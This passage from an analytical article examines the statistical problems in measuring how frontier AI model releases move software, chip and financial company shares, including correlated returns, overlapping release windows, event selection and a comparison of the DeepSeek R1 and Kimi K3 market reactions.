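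The result for financial companies also fits poorly with the COBOL explanation, because cheaper modernization should have raised their value. American Express, one of these companies, fell 7.2 percent after Citrini published its memo on February 22. The fall most likely came on the first day of Gong's window, and it alone would lower the average return of sixteen companies by 0.45 percentage points before any adjustment. Gong calls the analysis exploratory, and its best-supported finding is the gap between the two groups, since the same benchmark applies to both.

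### Few independent events

Eight service companies that fall on the same day for the same reason are not eight separate pieces of evidence. A standard error that treats them as independent is too small by a factor that depends on the number of companies (n) and the correlation between their abnormal returns (ρ):

**√[(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)]**

If the correlation were 0.3, Gong's standard error for the service companies would rise from 1.40 to about 2.9 points. The t-statistic would drop from 4.6 to about 2.2 for the service companies and from 4.6 to 1.6 for the financial companies. The true correlation may be lower or higher, but shares of similar companies rarely move independently in a week of heavy selling.

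Studies of many releases are more reliable than studies of one, provided that the releases are far enough apart. Suppose the abnormal return of a basket of software shares has a daily standard deviation of one percentage point. With three-day windows, a researcher would need about 12 independent releases for a true effect of 1 percent to equal two standard errors, and about 48 for an effect of half a percent.

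The calendar of 29 releases provides fewer than 29 independent tests because frontier laboratories often release models within days of each other. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so windows that run from each release to the fifth day after it share five of their six days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out three days apart in February 2025, and there were five frontier releases between November 12 and December 11 of that year.

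Choosing events because prices moved is a separate problem. Gong made February 24 the main event partly because that date separated the groups of companies most clearly. The plugin launch is famous for a similar reason, because few people write about a release that investors ignored. If 40 releases had no effect on the same basket of software shares, the worst of the 40 three-day returns would still typically be about −3.7 percent. A researcher who studied only that release would wrongly report a large reaction to AI.

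Borri and colleagues avoided this by drawing up a calendar of major releases and keeping to the release dates. They counted DeepSeek R1 from January 20, although they also listed January 27 as the day US investors recognized its importance. But the calendar covers only models, and new products may matter more for software companies. It includes Opus 4.6 but leaves out the Cowork plugins, which were a new use of an existing product.

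Other news also affects share prices during the windows. Software companies publish results four times a year, and a weak forecast from Salesforce or ServiceNow can move the whole sector. A change in expected interest rates has more effect on companies whose profits are expected far in the future, so subtracting the market's return removes only part of that effect. When hedge funds that have bet on chip shares and against software shares close those positions, software shares rise and chip shares fall without any news about AI.

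Chip-share returns seem to explain part of the return gap between the companies most and least exposed to AI. The gap was 0.60 percent a week, but it shrank to 0.35 percent when the measure of exposure allowed for chip-share returns. In weeks without a frontier release, the gap was 0.34 percent. Investors therefore seem to revise their views between releases too, and an event study misses those revisions.

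### Two Chinese models with different effects

Taboga compared the reaction to DeepSeek R1 with the reaction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Both models were close to the best available at the time. US share indices fell by almost the same amount after each release, but the companies that lost most were very different in the two cases.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
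| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

Taboga attributes the different market reactions to what investors learned from each release. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model, o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI companies might need far fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens per task that running a standard set of tests was only 29 percent cheaper. It mattered mainly as another strong competitor, and the shares that fell most were those of Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese laboratories with similar models and few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models,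 but they have large customer bases and other sources of income, and their shares hardly moved.

These are price changes with no estimate of a normal return subtracted, and Taboga does not treat them as effects of the releases. Both periods fell in earnings seasons. In July, chip shares were also falling generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Such news could just as easily have hidden part of a reaction as exaggerated it, so the figures aren't an upper limit on the releases' effect.

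If the explanation is right, a model's capability is a poor guide to which shares will fall, because that depends on what the release shows about costs and competition. Microsoft, the only large software vendor in the comparison, did better than the Nasdaq 100 both times. That is weak evidence about the sector, because Microsoft also rents out computing power and owned part of OpenAI.

The apparent effect of Kimi K3 on software shares in general depends on how long after its release the change in prices is measured. The release came a week before the sector's July low, which was followed by a rally. Prices would probably show a loss over a short period and a large gain over a long one, but neither result would be strong evidence of Kimi K3's effect.

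The DeepSeek episode also shows that investors can react strongly and be wrong. Taboga reports that demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1's release, and that the use of closed models kept growing alongside that of open ones. DeepSeek had supplied most of the cost figures itself, and later analyses cast doubt on them. An event study of Nvidia's fall would have correctly found a large abnormal return, but anyone who took that return as proof that cheap models would reduce chip demand would have made a bad forecast. Likewise, a fall in software shares does not prove that customers will cancel their subscriptions.

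### Stronger models and rising shares in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The software index still finished its best quarter since 2020 and reached its high for the year on October 6. If every advance in AI made software companies less valuable, their shares should have fallen.

Much of that gain came before the releases, but not all of it. The sector had risen 24 percent by late August and about 35 percent by October 6, both measured from the July low. The rise over the last six weeks, which include both releases, was therefore about 9 percent:

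**1.35 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.09**

People who still expect disruption can reply that share prices respond to surprises. The invented company from the valuation example is worth $28.0 billion if AI disrupts it and $74.1 billion if it doesn't. Suppose a strong new model would raise investors' estimate of the chance of disruption to 50 percent, and a weak one would lower it to 34 percent. If investors consider both equally likely, their estimate before the release is 42 percent, and they value the company at $54.7 billion. A strong model then lowers the value by about 7 percent, to $51.1 billion.

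If investors were already 90 percent sure that the model would be strong, they would start at 48.4 percent and a value of $51.8 billion. A strong model would then lower the share price by only 1.4 percent, while a weak one would raise it by 13 percent. Software shares could even rise on the release of the most capable model so far, if investors had feared a more capable one.

This reply is correct but limited, and it helps explain why the plugins could hurt share prices so much. They were only instructions for an existing agent, but they may have surprised investors by showing that an AI laboratory was preparing products for lawyers, accountants and salespeople. The September models were more capable, but by then investors already knew that the laboratories wanted this business.

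The reply is weak because it can explain any result. A fall in share prices can be taken as confirmation that AI threatens software, and a rise as evidence that investors had expected worse. To test the reply, a researcher would need a record of what investors expected before each release, such as published forecasts of the model's test scores or analysts' notes on what it would do. Without such a record, the September releases are evidence against the simple claim that better models lower software share prices, but they don't show how likely disruption is.

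The quarter's other news, such as strong earnings and takeover talks, could also have outweighed a negative reaction. A study of the few days around each September release would exclude most of that news. But with only two events, an average reaction smaller than about 2.4 percent in the software basket described above would be hard to tell from noise.

The release of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 is even harder to use as evidence. A window from three trading days before the release to three after includes November 5, when the year's AI winners fell sharply just after the US midterm elections. Investors might have needed a week to work out what the new model meant for software companies, since the reaction to DeepSeek R1 didn't come until the fifth trading day after its release. But a window that runs to the sixth trading day includes November 17, when IGV fell 3.29 percent for reasons that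 remain unclear.
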